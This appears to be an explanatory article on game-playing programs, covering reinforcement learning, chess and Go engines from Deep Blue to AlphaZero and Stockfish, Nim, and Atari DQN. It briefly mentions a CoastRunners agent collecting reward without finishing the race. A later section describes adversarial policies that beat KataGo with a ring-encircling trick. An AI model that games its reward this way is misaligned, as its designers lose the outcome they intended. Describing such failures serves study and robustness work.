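# Learned and hand-written game-playing programs: objectives, observations and the cost of compute

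## The parts of a game-playing program, and the argument for computation

A game-playing program chooses the moves for one side of a game, such as chess, a short arcade game or a role-playing adventure that takes a person many hours. Such programs are nearly as old as computers. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the classic design of a chess program to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

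Programmers can write a game-playing program's rules of play by hand, or write a procedure that learns to play from recorded games and from practice. Learning takes computation, sometimes an enormous amount, while writing the rules by hand requires time from people who understand the game. Many strong programs mix the two, and AI researchers have long disagreed about how much of the hand-written part is worth keeping as computation gets cheaper.

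### Pong, played by a script and by a network

Pong, Atari's video version of table tennis, is simple enough to show all the parts of a game-playing program. Two paddles guard the left and right edges of the screen, a ball bounces between them, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. The program that controls one paddle is the *agent*. At each step it receives an *observation* and returns an *action*, here "up", "down" or "stay". The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. A raw observation is the screen a human player would see, which on the Atari 2600 is 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers. A structured observation is a handful of game variables, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle, which an interface supplies directly.

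A script is a policy that somebody wrote by hand. For Pong three lines will do:

```
if the ball is above the paddle: move up
if the ball is below the paddle: move down
otherwise: stay
```

This player needs no training and almost no computation, and anyone can tell what it will do by reading it. But the three lines are useless for any other game, and they rely on code that somebody had to write to extract the two heights.

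The learned player can start from the pixels. A neural network multiplies the 100,800 numbers by adjustable weights, passes the sums through a second layer of weights, and produces one number: the probability of moving up rather than down. The weights start out random, so at first the paddle jitters on the spot. The designers never tell the network where the ball is. What they do supply is a *reward*, a number that the agent receives after every action: +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent's own paddle, and 0 the rest of the time. Training changes the weights so as to increase the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones discounted:

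Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

R is the reward at each step, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers usually pick. With γ at 0.99, a point earned twenty steps after the next step counts for 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82 of a point. With γ at 0.9, it counts for about 0.12. A low γ can speed up learning, but the agent then gives less weight to distant rewards.

The designers' *objective*, which is separate from the reward, is a program that wins at Pong. The reward expresses that objective well in Pong, but the reward in the racing game CoastRunners did not capture what its designers wanted, and a boat accumulated reward without finishing the race.

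### How trial and error changes a policy

Reinforcement learning is the general name for this kind of training, and its main difficulty is that rewards come late. Plaat points out that in most games only the final positions carry a reward, so the learning procedure has to determine which of the many earlier actions led to it. Pong gives a reward for every point, but even there the stroke that won the point comes many frames before the reward.

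Value learning deals with the delay by estimating the return to expect from each situation. Write V(s) for the estimate in situation s. After every step the program compares that estimate with what happened next and corrects it slightly:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next situation and α is a learning rate. Suppose the estimate is 0.2 when the ball leaves the agent's paddle and 0.6 one step later, when the opponent is out of position. With no reward yet, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bracket comes to 0.394, and the first estimate rises from 0.2 to about 0.24. Over many games, the value of a won point spreads backwards to the strokes that led to it. If the program keeps one estimate for each action in each situation, it can use them as a policy by taking the action with the highest estimate. Perhaps one time in ten it tries a different action, because an agent that never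 experiments may miss something better.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The agent plays, picking its actions at random according to its current probabilities. For each action the program computes how to shift the weights θ so that this action becomes more likely, and then scales the shift by the return that followed:

Δθ ∝ Gₜ ∇ log π(Aₜ | Sₜ)

The symbol π stands for the policy, A for the action and S for the situation. A positive return makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. This is crude because a good stroke in a lost rally counts as a mistake, and the error averages out only over a great many rallies. Karpathy (2016) explained the method with Pong in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. After three nights on a laptop and about 8,000 matches, his network played slightly better than the game's built-in, hand-coded opponent. Actor-critic methods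 combine the two approaches to reduce the noise. They subtract the estimated value from the return, so an action becomes more likely only when it turned out better than expected.

In *self-play*, the agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does and nobody has to program them. *Search* means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. A classic chess program combines search with an evaluation function, which scores how good each position looks. Programmers can write that function by hand, or a network can learn it. Search needs the rules of the game, or some model of them, to simulate moves. *Behaviour cloning* trains a network to reproduce recorded human or expert actions, without using reward. It spares the agent the long early phase of random play, though Plaat notes that a supervised learner like this cannot go beyond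 the examples in its database. Designers can follow cloning with trial-and-error learning.

### Where designers' knowledge enters a learned player

The Pong network starts with no strategy, but its designers made many decisions about Pong before training began. These decisions fall into six categories, which also apply to far larger systems.

| Place | What designers decide | Example in Pong |
|---|---|---|
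| Observations | Pixels or extracted variables, and any processing | Subtract the previous frame from the current one, so that motion shows |
| Permitted actions | Which controls the agent has, and how often it may choose | Only "up" and "down", with each choice held for four frames |
| Reward | Which events earn a number, how large, and how steep the discount | +1 and −1 for points; a bonus for touching the ball would be a shaped reward |
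| Training situations | Opponents, starting positions, human examples, and their order | A slow ball first, a fast one later (a curriculum) |
| Simulator | The copy of the game for practice: its speed and its fidelity | An emulator that runs faster than the real console |
| Network structure | Layers, memory, and built-in assumptions about the input | Layers that detect a ball in the same way anywhere on the screen |

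Some of these decisions seem minor but still change what the agent learns. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) examines the standard recipe for Atari games, which shrinks each colour frame to an 84-by-84 grey grid, stacks four grids together, repeats every chosen action a fixed number of times, and clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping keeps rewards comparable across games, but it also changes the task. If one target is worth 10 points and another 100, both now give a reward of 1, so the agent learns to score often rather than to score high. Learning is also sensitive to the discount, γ. In a toy world of nine positions in a row, a simple agent learned best with γ between 0.5 and 0.9.

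Hessel and colleagues then replaced several of these hand-set choices with components that adjust themselves during training. Across 57 Atari games, the adaptive agent remained competitive, doing better in some games and worse in others. They also tested both agents, without further tuning, on 28 continuous control tasks, a different kind of problem. There the adaptive agent did much better than the one with the Atari settings. So part of what had looked like a general learning method was knowledge about Atari games that did not carry over. The researchers still chose the adaptive agent's two image-processing layers and 256-unit memory themselves.

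### Units of cost

The simplest measure of training is the number of *environment steps*. In each step, the agent makes one decision and the game advances. Papers that count frames may report a figure several times larger for the same amount of play, since an agent that holds each action for four frames makes only one decision in that time. The number of steps measures how much experience the agent had, but not how much computation each step took.

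A *GPU-hour* is one graphics processor in use for one hour. Processors differ a great deal from one year to the next, so comparisons over time need a count of operations. The usual large unit is the *petaflop/s-day*: 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), an analysis by the AI company OpenAI, used it to compare well-known training runs and showed how to convert. AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, trained for about five and a half days on two graphics processors, which makes 264 GPU-hours. Each processor could do at most 0.00158 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and OpenAI assumed that training used a third of that peak:

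2 processors × 0.00158 × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

Counting the network's operations directly gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, which is close agreement for a method that OpenAI expects to be right only within a factor of two or three. OpenAI's figure for an early Atari-playing network, 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, includes the arithmetic of the learning updates but not the work of running the games.

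A program uses compute to choose each move as well as to train, and the two amounts can be very different. The Pong script needs no training and almost no compute to run. A search-based chess program may involve little or no learning but examine a vast number of positions before every move. A large network may take months to train and then choose an action in a fraction of a second. Programs also take engineers' time, which is harder to find out than either amount of compute. Hessel and colleagues describe it as often hidden, because a team takes over settings that worked in earlier research on the same games without knowing how much data or effort went into finding them.

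### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) draws on seventy years of AI research to argue that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually outperform others by a clear margin. He reasons that the price of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but researchers tend to plan as though the amount available to them were fixed. Under that assumption, the sensible way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. But far more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.

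Sutton's first example is chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive, deep search with special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods that drew on human understanding of the game. Sutton recalls that they were dismayed, and said that brute force might have won this time but was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Go followed about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using knowledge of the game's special features to avoid search. In Sutton's account, that effort proved irrelevant or worse once programs applied search at scale, together with values learned through self-play. He groups search and learning as the two techniques that can use almost any amount of computation. But by his own account learning played no big role in the 1997 victory, so that victory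 is evidence for search. Deep Blue's evaluation of positions also still depended a good deal on human tuning.

Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term and that knowledge and computation need not conflict. But he argues that they do conflict in practice, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and researchers grow attached to the approach they have invested in. He adds that hand-built knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale up, so progress levels off. He also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex and that any list of concepts a researcher writes down will be too simple, so designers should build in only the methods for discovering those contents.

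Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He does not dispute that learned systems had overtaken hand-built ones in many areas, but he objects that the comparison leaves out human work. Networks that label images work as well as they do because people designed their first layers to recognise an object wherever it appears in the frame. He thinks that making the network learn this too would multiply the computation many times over. Where the structure lacks knowledge, people supply it by choosing and labelling the training data, or by designing a training regime for the problem. Brooks calls this "sleight of hand", because the human work has moved and is no longer counted. He wants researchers to judge a solution by everything it requires, including human ingenuity, electricity and budgets that only very large companies can afford.

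Sutton and Brooks agree that modern vision networks keep convolution, but they disagree about how much it matters. Sutton sees it as a small remnant after researchers threw out nearly everything else, while Brooks sees it as part of what makes the method work at all.

Brooks and Sutton disagree more sharply about the supply of computation. Brooks expected Sutton's argument to weaken as Moore's law, the steady gain in what a single chip can do, slowed. OpenAI had found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, mainly because researchers used more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. That kind of growth could have continued even if single chips improved more slowly. But spending grew along with efficiency, and Brooks wanted that cost counted.

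Games can test both claims, with some care over what counts as evidence. Sutton's claim concerns the long run, so a script that beats a network this year does not refute it. The claim would be weaker if hand-written knowledge kept improving play while computation grew a thousandfold. Brooks's claim would be weaker if the decisions under the six headings became fewer and more generic from one system to the next, without a matching rise in human work elsewhere.

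## Chess and Go: from hand-tuned evaluation to learned evaluation

Deep Blue, the chess machine in Sutton's first example, contained a great deal of human knowledge. Its evaluation function recognised roughly 8,000 patterns on the board, and its designers set most of the values by hand, as Campbell, Hoane and Hsu explained in *Deep Blue* (2002). In slides for Hot Chips, a conference on computer chips, the designers said they aimed to include every evaluation term from the chess books, add terms for every known weakness of chess computers, and leave room for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared. The chips that ran the evaluation function also made the search fast. Each of the machine's 30 nodes had 16 of these chips, 480 in all, and together they examined 200 million positions a second on average.

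### A hand-written evaluation and the search around it

Later chess programs kept this design for two decades. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the version of Stockfish, an open-source program, that won the main computer championship of 2016. It scored a position by multiplying each hand-written feature φ by a weight w and adding up the results:

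v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Suppose a toy version has four features and uses the usual piece values (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5). If White has a rook, two bishops and five pawns, and Black has a rook, a bishop, a knight and six pawns, White is one pawn behind.

| Feature | White | Black | Weight | Effect on White's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material, in pawns | 16 | 17 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
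| Has both bishops | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Doubled pawns | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Available moves | 34 | 24 | 0.05 | +0.50 |
| Total | | | | +0.25 |

White is slightly ahead despite the missing pawn. But if the weight on available moves were 0.02 instead of 0.05, the total would be −0.05 and Black would be ahead. Stockfish's developers set such weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

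The search then looks for the move that leads to the best score, assuming each side plays its best moves. Alpha-beta pruning gets the same result while examining fewer positions. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees White +0.25, then tries a second move and finds that Black has a reply that wins a bishop. It can reject the second move without examining Black's other replies, because they could only lower that move's score further.

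Much of the remaining search code is chess knowledge too. The evaluation is unreliable in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the count puts White nine points ahead. Stockfish therefore plays out pending captures and checks before it counts. Another shortcut relies on the assumption that moving is better than passing, which lets the program discard many lines with little computation. The assumption fails in *zugzwang*, where every legal move makes the player's position worse than passing would, so the developers added rules to guess when zugzwang is unlikely.

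### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Plaat recalls that Go programs had been stuck at about strong amateur level for years, and that experts expected a program of grandmaster strength to take at least another decade. Then in March 2016 AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol four games to one.

AlphaGo still learned from human players, training first on thousands of games by amateurs and professionals (DeepMind, 2017). Its policy network learned to predict expert moves and then improved by policy gradients. Its value network learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which samples promising continuations instead of trying every move, used the policy network to narrow down the moves. The search then evaluated the resulting positions with the value network and with quick playouts to the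 end of the game.

The next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the two networks with one, which takes the stones on the board and the recent history as input. It returns a probability p for every move and a value v for the position. Both outputs are useless before training, but afterwards v should be near 1 if the player to move should win and near −1 if that player should lose.

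To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. For each move it stores the network's probability P, the number of visits N so far, and the average value Q of the positions that those visits reached. Each simulation picks the move with the highest Q + U, where U is a bonus for moves that the network favours but the search has rarely tried:

U = k · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

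With k set to 1, an invented position with three legal moves might look like this after 100 simulations:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The next simulation goes to B, although A has the better average. It continues down the tree in the same way until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The program then runs the network once on that position and averages the new value into Q for every move along the path, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.

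When the simulations end, the visit counts become a new set of probabilities, π. Here they are 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and the program picks its move from them. It plays both sides until the game ends, and then labels every position with the result z: +1 if the player to move there went on to win, −1 if not. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

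The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gave 0.4 to a position that led to a win, the term is 0.6², or 0.36. The second term penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search produced. It is 0.66 for the three moves above and would be 0.54, its minimum, if the network had matched the search exactly. The last term keeps the weights small.

The loop works because the search usually picks stronger moves than the network would alone, so the network improves by learning to copy them. The next round of searches then starts from a better network. Search also helps after training: the final program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

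The program played 4.9 million games in three days of training. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It used 4 TPUs (Google's processors for neural networks) in that match, while the older version used 48. A larger network trained for about 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had the same algorithm and architecture but also used human games and hand-made features.

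Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network only on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player surpassed it in playing strength within 24 hours. So a program can get better at imitating experts without getting better at Go. But the self-taught player was slow to learn ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, which human beginners learn in their first lessons.

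### AlphaZero: one recipe for three games

AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Chess games can end in draws, so the reward became −1, 0 or +1. A Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its meaning, and AlphaGo Zero had used this to get eight training positions out of one. Silver and colleagues dropped this step because it does not work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. The settings were the same for all three games, except that the amount of random exploration depended on the typical number of legal moves.

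AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, but it needed a lot of hardware. It used 5,000 TPUs to play the games it learned from and 64 newer ones to update the network. Those four hours covered 300,000 of the 700,000 training steps, so at that rate the full chess run took a little over nine hours, or about 47,000 TPU-hours of self-play.

In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 to 8 with two draws, and the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its evaluation had to be far more informative per position. Critics thought Stockfish was held back because it ran on 64 threads with only 1 GB of memory for positions it had already searched. In a 2018 journal paper, the team reported a 1,000-game match in which Stockfish had more memory.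 AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

The team used the same method for each game but trained a separate network for each, so the chess network could not play shogi. They gave the program the exact rules, which it used both to play practice games and to look ahead. They also encoded the board as a stack of grids based on the rules, and chose the architecture and the reward. They did not program in chess knowledge such as that bishops are worth about three pawns, or that doubled pawns are weak.

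### Marcus's objection, and MuZero

Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) because people had developed tree search over decades and built it into the programs, along with the rules and a network structure suited to board games. He therefore saw the AlphaGo programs as evidence for built-in machinery, rather than against it.

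The AlphaGo Zero experiments support the view that a network's structure matters. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games. Switching to a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. A program with a 600-point lead over its opponent wins about 97% of the time. People chose both of these changes to the architecture.

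Marcus is right that "tabula rasa" is an overstatement, but AlphaZero's built-in parts, unlike Deep Blue's, were mostly not knowledge about how to play well. Tree search works in any game with known rules, while an evaluation term for doubled pawns works only in chess. The network structure suited Go particularly well, because a pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board. Silver and colleagues conceded that it suited chess less well, but AlphaZero learned chess anyway.

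*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2020) describes MuZero. Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero does not use the rules of the game to look ahead during search. It uses three learned functions instead. The first turns the observed position into a list of numbers. The second takes that list and a possible move, and predicts the next list and any immediate reward. The third produces move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The lists do not have to describe a recognisable board, because the functions are trained only to predict rewards, values and moves.

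MuZero matched AlphaZero in the three board games without needing a perfect copy of the game to look ahead. It also learned Atari games, where there were no written rules to search with. It still depended partly on the rules, because a simulator ran the practice games and provided the results, and the program received a list of legal moves at the current position.

### Stockfish adopts a small network

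Stockfish's developers adopted learned evaluation but nothing else from AlphaZero, and kept their alpha-beta search with its many hand-engineered shortcuts. Since version 12, in 2020, Stockfish has used an NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" that Yu Nasu designed for shogi in 2018. The network replaced the weighted sum of hand-written features, first in part and then, with version 16.1 in 2024, completely.

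The network has to be extremely fast, because at 70 million positions a second on 64 threads, each thread has less than a microsecond per position. NNUE saves time by updating its first layer after each move instead of recomputing it, since a chess move changes very few of the inputs. These are mostly zeros, with a one for each piece on its current square. With 30 pieces to count and 256 sums in the first layer, a full computation takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions. After an ordinary move, the program only has to subtract the weights for the old square and add those for the new one, which takes 512 operations. The later layers are small, and the whole network runs on an ordinary processor.

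*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) reports ratings from August 2021 in which Stockfish 14, which had an NNUE, was rated 3555 and the older Stockfish 8, which had none, was rated 3375. The search also improved between the versions, so the network accounts for only part of the gain. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that follows AlphaZero's design, was rated 3336. Its comparison with Stockfish depends heavily on hardware, because a large network needs a graphics processor to play at full strength. Stockfish still headed the main rating lists in 2025.

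An example in Zhou and Riis shows why alpha-beta search remains useful. In a game against Stockfish 12, one position contained a forced checkmate in five moves. Leela's network ranked a different move higher, and its search failed to find the mate after examining more than a million positions. A conventional alpha-beta search would normally find such a mate almost instantly, because it does not depend on a network to guide it. In chess, then, evaluation came to be learned, but hand-engineered code still chose which positions to evaluate.

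### How weak opponents beat strong Go programs

Self-play also left weaknesses in Go programs that nobody noticed for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, a strong open-source program similar in design to AlphaZero. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it did not play Go well. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) mentions positions that beat such programs but would lose to relative newcomers.

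In the most reliable trick, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a large circle, then surrounds that circle from outside. KataGo evaluates the circle as safe until it can no longer be saved. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without computer help.

A plausible explanation is that KataGo had practised only against players like itself, which shared its blind spot and so never exploited it. If so, training on the missing positions should help, and KataGo's developer added some. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested that defence, along with repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none held against freshly trained attackers, most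 of which found another version of the ring.

### Nim: a short formula that self-play did not find

Go has no known formula for perfect play, so researchers cannot easily say how much of it a program has mastered. Nim is different. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the winning move, write the heap sizes in binary and check whether each column contains an odd or an even number of ones. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

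```
1 = 0001
3 = 0011
5 = 0101
7 = 0111
9 = 1001
--------
    1001
```

The bottom row, the *nim-sum*, has a 1 wherever the count is odd. A player who leaves a nim-sum of zero can always win. Here the only move that does so is taking the whole heap of nine. A script that plays perfectly needs only a few lines.

Zhou and Riis built an AlphaZero-style program for Nim and trained it on boards with five, six and seven heaps. They then checked how often its value output correctly classified positions as winning or losing.

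| Heaps | Possible positions | Correct value judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% |

On seven heaps, the value output was no better than chance, and the preferred moves were hardly better than random ones. A search of over four million simulations from the opening position still failed to identify a winning move. The program could also fail with five heaps. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the winning move is to take seven from the last heap, but the network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight, and the search tried the winning move only about nine times in more than four million simulations.

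Nim is hard for these networks because every heap matters. A chess board with one part covered still gives a rough idea of who is ahead, but hiding a single counter in Nim can leave no clue. Self-play adds to the difficulty because in early games between weak players, the player in the losing position often wins, and the network then learns from false labels.

Two control experiments support this explanation. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables on the five-heap board, and move accuracy roughly doubled, to about 80%. The tables did no better than the network at judging who was winning, however, and the researchers did not try them on seven heaps, where the value output had collapsed. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps. The best strategy was then to take one counter at a time, and the same network learned it within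 ten rounds of training. They tested only one kind of network, and they say they have not proved the task impossible for AlphaZero's method.

The same weakness appears in chess in a milder form. Zhou and Riis set up an endgame of kings and pawns that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's network gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one, but a search of only three positions corrected the error. On large Nim boards, the value output is too poor for the search to correct such errors.

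Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which wins from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which finds the best move in any position that can arise. A champion can steer the game towards positions it knows, and the Go attacks worked by steering KataGo away from such positions. In *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Queen Mary University of London's article on the Nim paper's 2026 publication in the journal *Machine Learning*, Riis argues that impressive performance alone does not prove that a system has learned the underlying principle.

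Changing the observation may help. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a web page about Riis's follow-up work, compares a network given only the current heaps with one also given the previous position. The first network stays near chance, while the second can learn a simpler rule, because a player who left a nim-sum of zero last turn only needs to see what the opponent changed and return the nim-sum to zero. A researcher who knew the theory of Nim supplied this extra information; the need for it was not discovered through the learning procedure.

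## Atari: one algorithm, the screen and the score

Unlike chess and Go programs, a program learning a video game usually isn't given the rules, but it can watch the screen, press buttons and see the score change. In 2013 a group of researchers released the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets AI agents play Atari 2600 games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the environment's creators liked these games because they were varied and interesting, and because outsiders had designed them, so AI researchers could not have biased them towards their own methods.

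The first learning programs for these games used hand-designed visual features. A team at DeepMind replaced those features with a neural network that took pixels as input, and used the same network design and learning procedure for every game.

### The deep Q-network

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called their program a deep Q-network, or DQN. Its input is the last four frames in the small grey format described earlier, since a single frame cannot show which way a ball is moving. Two layers detect visual patterns anywhere on the screen, and a third combines them. The output is one number for each of the game's joystick actions, which range from 4 to 18 depending on the game.

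Each number is an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. It starts training by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions falls to one in ten over the first million frames.

As in the value learning described earlier, the program corrects this estimate after each action. The target it moves towards is

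y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The "max" picks the best action available in the next situation. If the game has ended, y is just r.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Suppose the agent moves left and a brick breaks, for a reward of 1. In the next situation the network's estimates are 2.0 for left, 2.4 for staying still and 1.9 for right. With γ at 0.99, the target is

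y = 1 + 0.99 × 2.4 = 3.376

If the network's estimate for moving left was 3.0, it was too low by 0.376. A toy output with two incoming signals, 0.5 and 1.0, each with a weight of 2, would give the same estimate: 0.5 × 2 + 1.0 × 2 = 3.0. Each weight moves by the learning rate times the error times its signal. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 2.0188 and 2.0376, and the new estimate is about 3.05. The real network makes the same kind of correction through all its layers, using 32 recorded actions at a time.

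Training on each frame as it arrives works badly, because consecutive frames are almost identical. The agent's actions also determine what it sees next. If it starts to favour moving left, most of its new data will come from the left side of the screen. DQN therefore keeps the most recent million frames in a *replay memory* and trains on random samples from it, which also lets it learn from the same event more than once. In *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), Kumaran and Hassabis of DeepMind report that performance fell severely without the replay memory.

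The target causes another problem because it depends on the network being trained. Raising the estimate for one screen tends to raise the estimates for similar screens, including the next one, so the target rises too. The 2015 version of DQN computed its targets with a frozen copy of the network, called the *target network*, and replaced the copy at intervals. In the example, the 2.4 would stay the same until the next replacement.

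In 2013 the team trained its algorithm on seven games, for 10 million frames each. The human scores below are an expert player's median scores after about two hours of playing each game.

| Game | Best earlier learner in the comparison | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
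| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN had to learn to detect objects for itself, while the earlier learning programs had more help. Their designers subtracted the background and gave each of the console's 128 colours its own input channel. Many Atari games draw each kind of object in its own colour, so this came close to giving the program a labelled map of the objects.

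Mnih and colleagues also compared DQN with HyperNEAT, which evolves networks by trial and selection. HyperNEAT's best version got the positions of objects from a hand-written detector. Judged by each program's highest score in a single play, DQN won six of the seven games and HyperNEAT won Space Invaders, by 1,720 to 1,075. But HyperNEAT relied on finding a fixed sequence of moves that exploited the game. A memorised sequence would have failed for DQN, because 5% of its actions were random.

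The 2015 version of DQN was trained on 49 games, with about 38 days' worth of play for each. It beat earlier learning methods on 43 of them, and on more than half it scored above 75% of a professional games tester's level. It did worst against the tester in games that need longer plans. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and knocked them out from there.

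### What the designers still chose

DQN's reward was the change in the game's score. The researchers didn't have to invent a reward for each game because Atari's programmers had already decided what earned points.

Mnih and colleagues then applied the reward clipping described earlier, turning every gain into +1 and every loss into −1 during training. Imagine a shooting game in which the player has time for only one of these plans:

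| Plan | Points in the game | Sum of clipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot three small targets worth 10 each | 30 | 3 |
| Shoot one large target worth 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Collect 10 points, then lose 100 | −90 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

A player who wants points should choose the large target, but the clipped rewards favour the three small ones. Clipping also makes the third plan look no worse than doing nothing. The researchers trained the agent on these clipped rewards but tested it on the real score.

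Reward clipping is still common. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) describes an agent that reduces each Atari reward to its sign, as DQN did.

The agent also saw the screen and chose an action only on every fourth frame. Running the game takes much less computation than running the network, so the agent could play roughly four times as many games with about the same computation. In Space Invaders, however, the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible on every fourth frame, so Mnih and colleagues used every third frame for that game. This was the only setting they changed between games. Later programs commonly take the brighter value of each pixel from two consecutive frames, which solves the problem without a separate setting for Space Invaders.

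In games with a life counter, the 2015 version also treated a lost life as the end of the game during training. A player who misses the ball in Breakout loses a life but no points. Without the rule, if the network predicted a return of 2.4 from the remaining lives, the target after a miss would be 0.99 × 2.4, or about 2.4, and the mistake would look almost harmless. The rule makes the target 0 instead. The designers used the emulator's life counter to build in their own view that losing a life is bad.

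None of these choices is a strategy for Breakout or Pong, and nearly all of them applied to every game. They required less human work on each game than writing an object detector would. But the human decisions about reward and timing could still change what the agent learned.

### Montezuma's Revenge and the cost of exploration

The 2015 DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores an underground temple full of traps. To score any points, the player has to climb down ladders, avoid a rolling skull and reach a key. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that games of this kind may require hundreds of actions before the first reward.

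A random player is very unlikely to reach the key. If the route had 20 moments where only one of three choices was safe, a random player would get through about once in 3.5 billion (3²⁰) attempts. Until the player reaches the key, every reward is zero, so the Q-learning targets contain no information about which moves are good.

One remedy is to add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. DeepMind's Never Give Up agent used

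bonus = e × min(max(α, 1), 5)

Here e measures how different the current situation is from others in the same game, and α measures how unfamiliar it is over the whole of training. α is computed from the error of a network trained to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The error is large for new screens and shrinks as they become familiar. The agent trains on the game's reward plus β times the bonus.

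With β at 0.3, a new room with e = 0.5 and α = 3 gives a bonus of 1.5, which adds 0.45 to the reward. Once the room is familiar and α has fallen below 1, the same e adds only 0.15. The agent is now rewarded for moving on through the temple before it has found a key.

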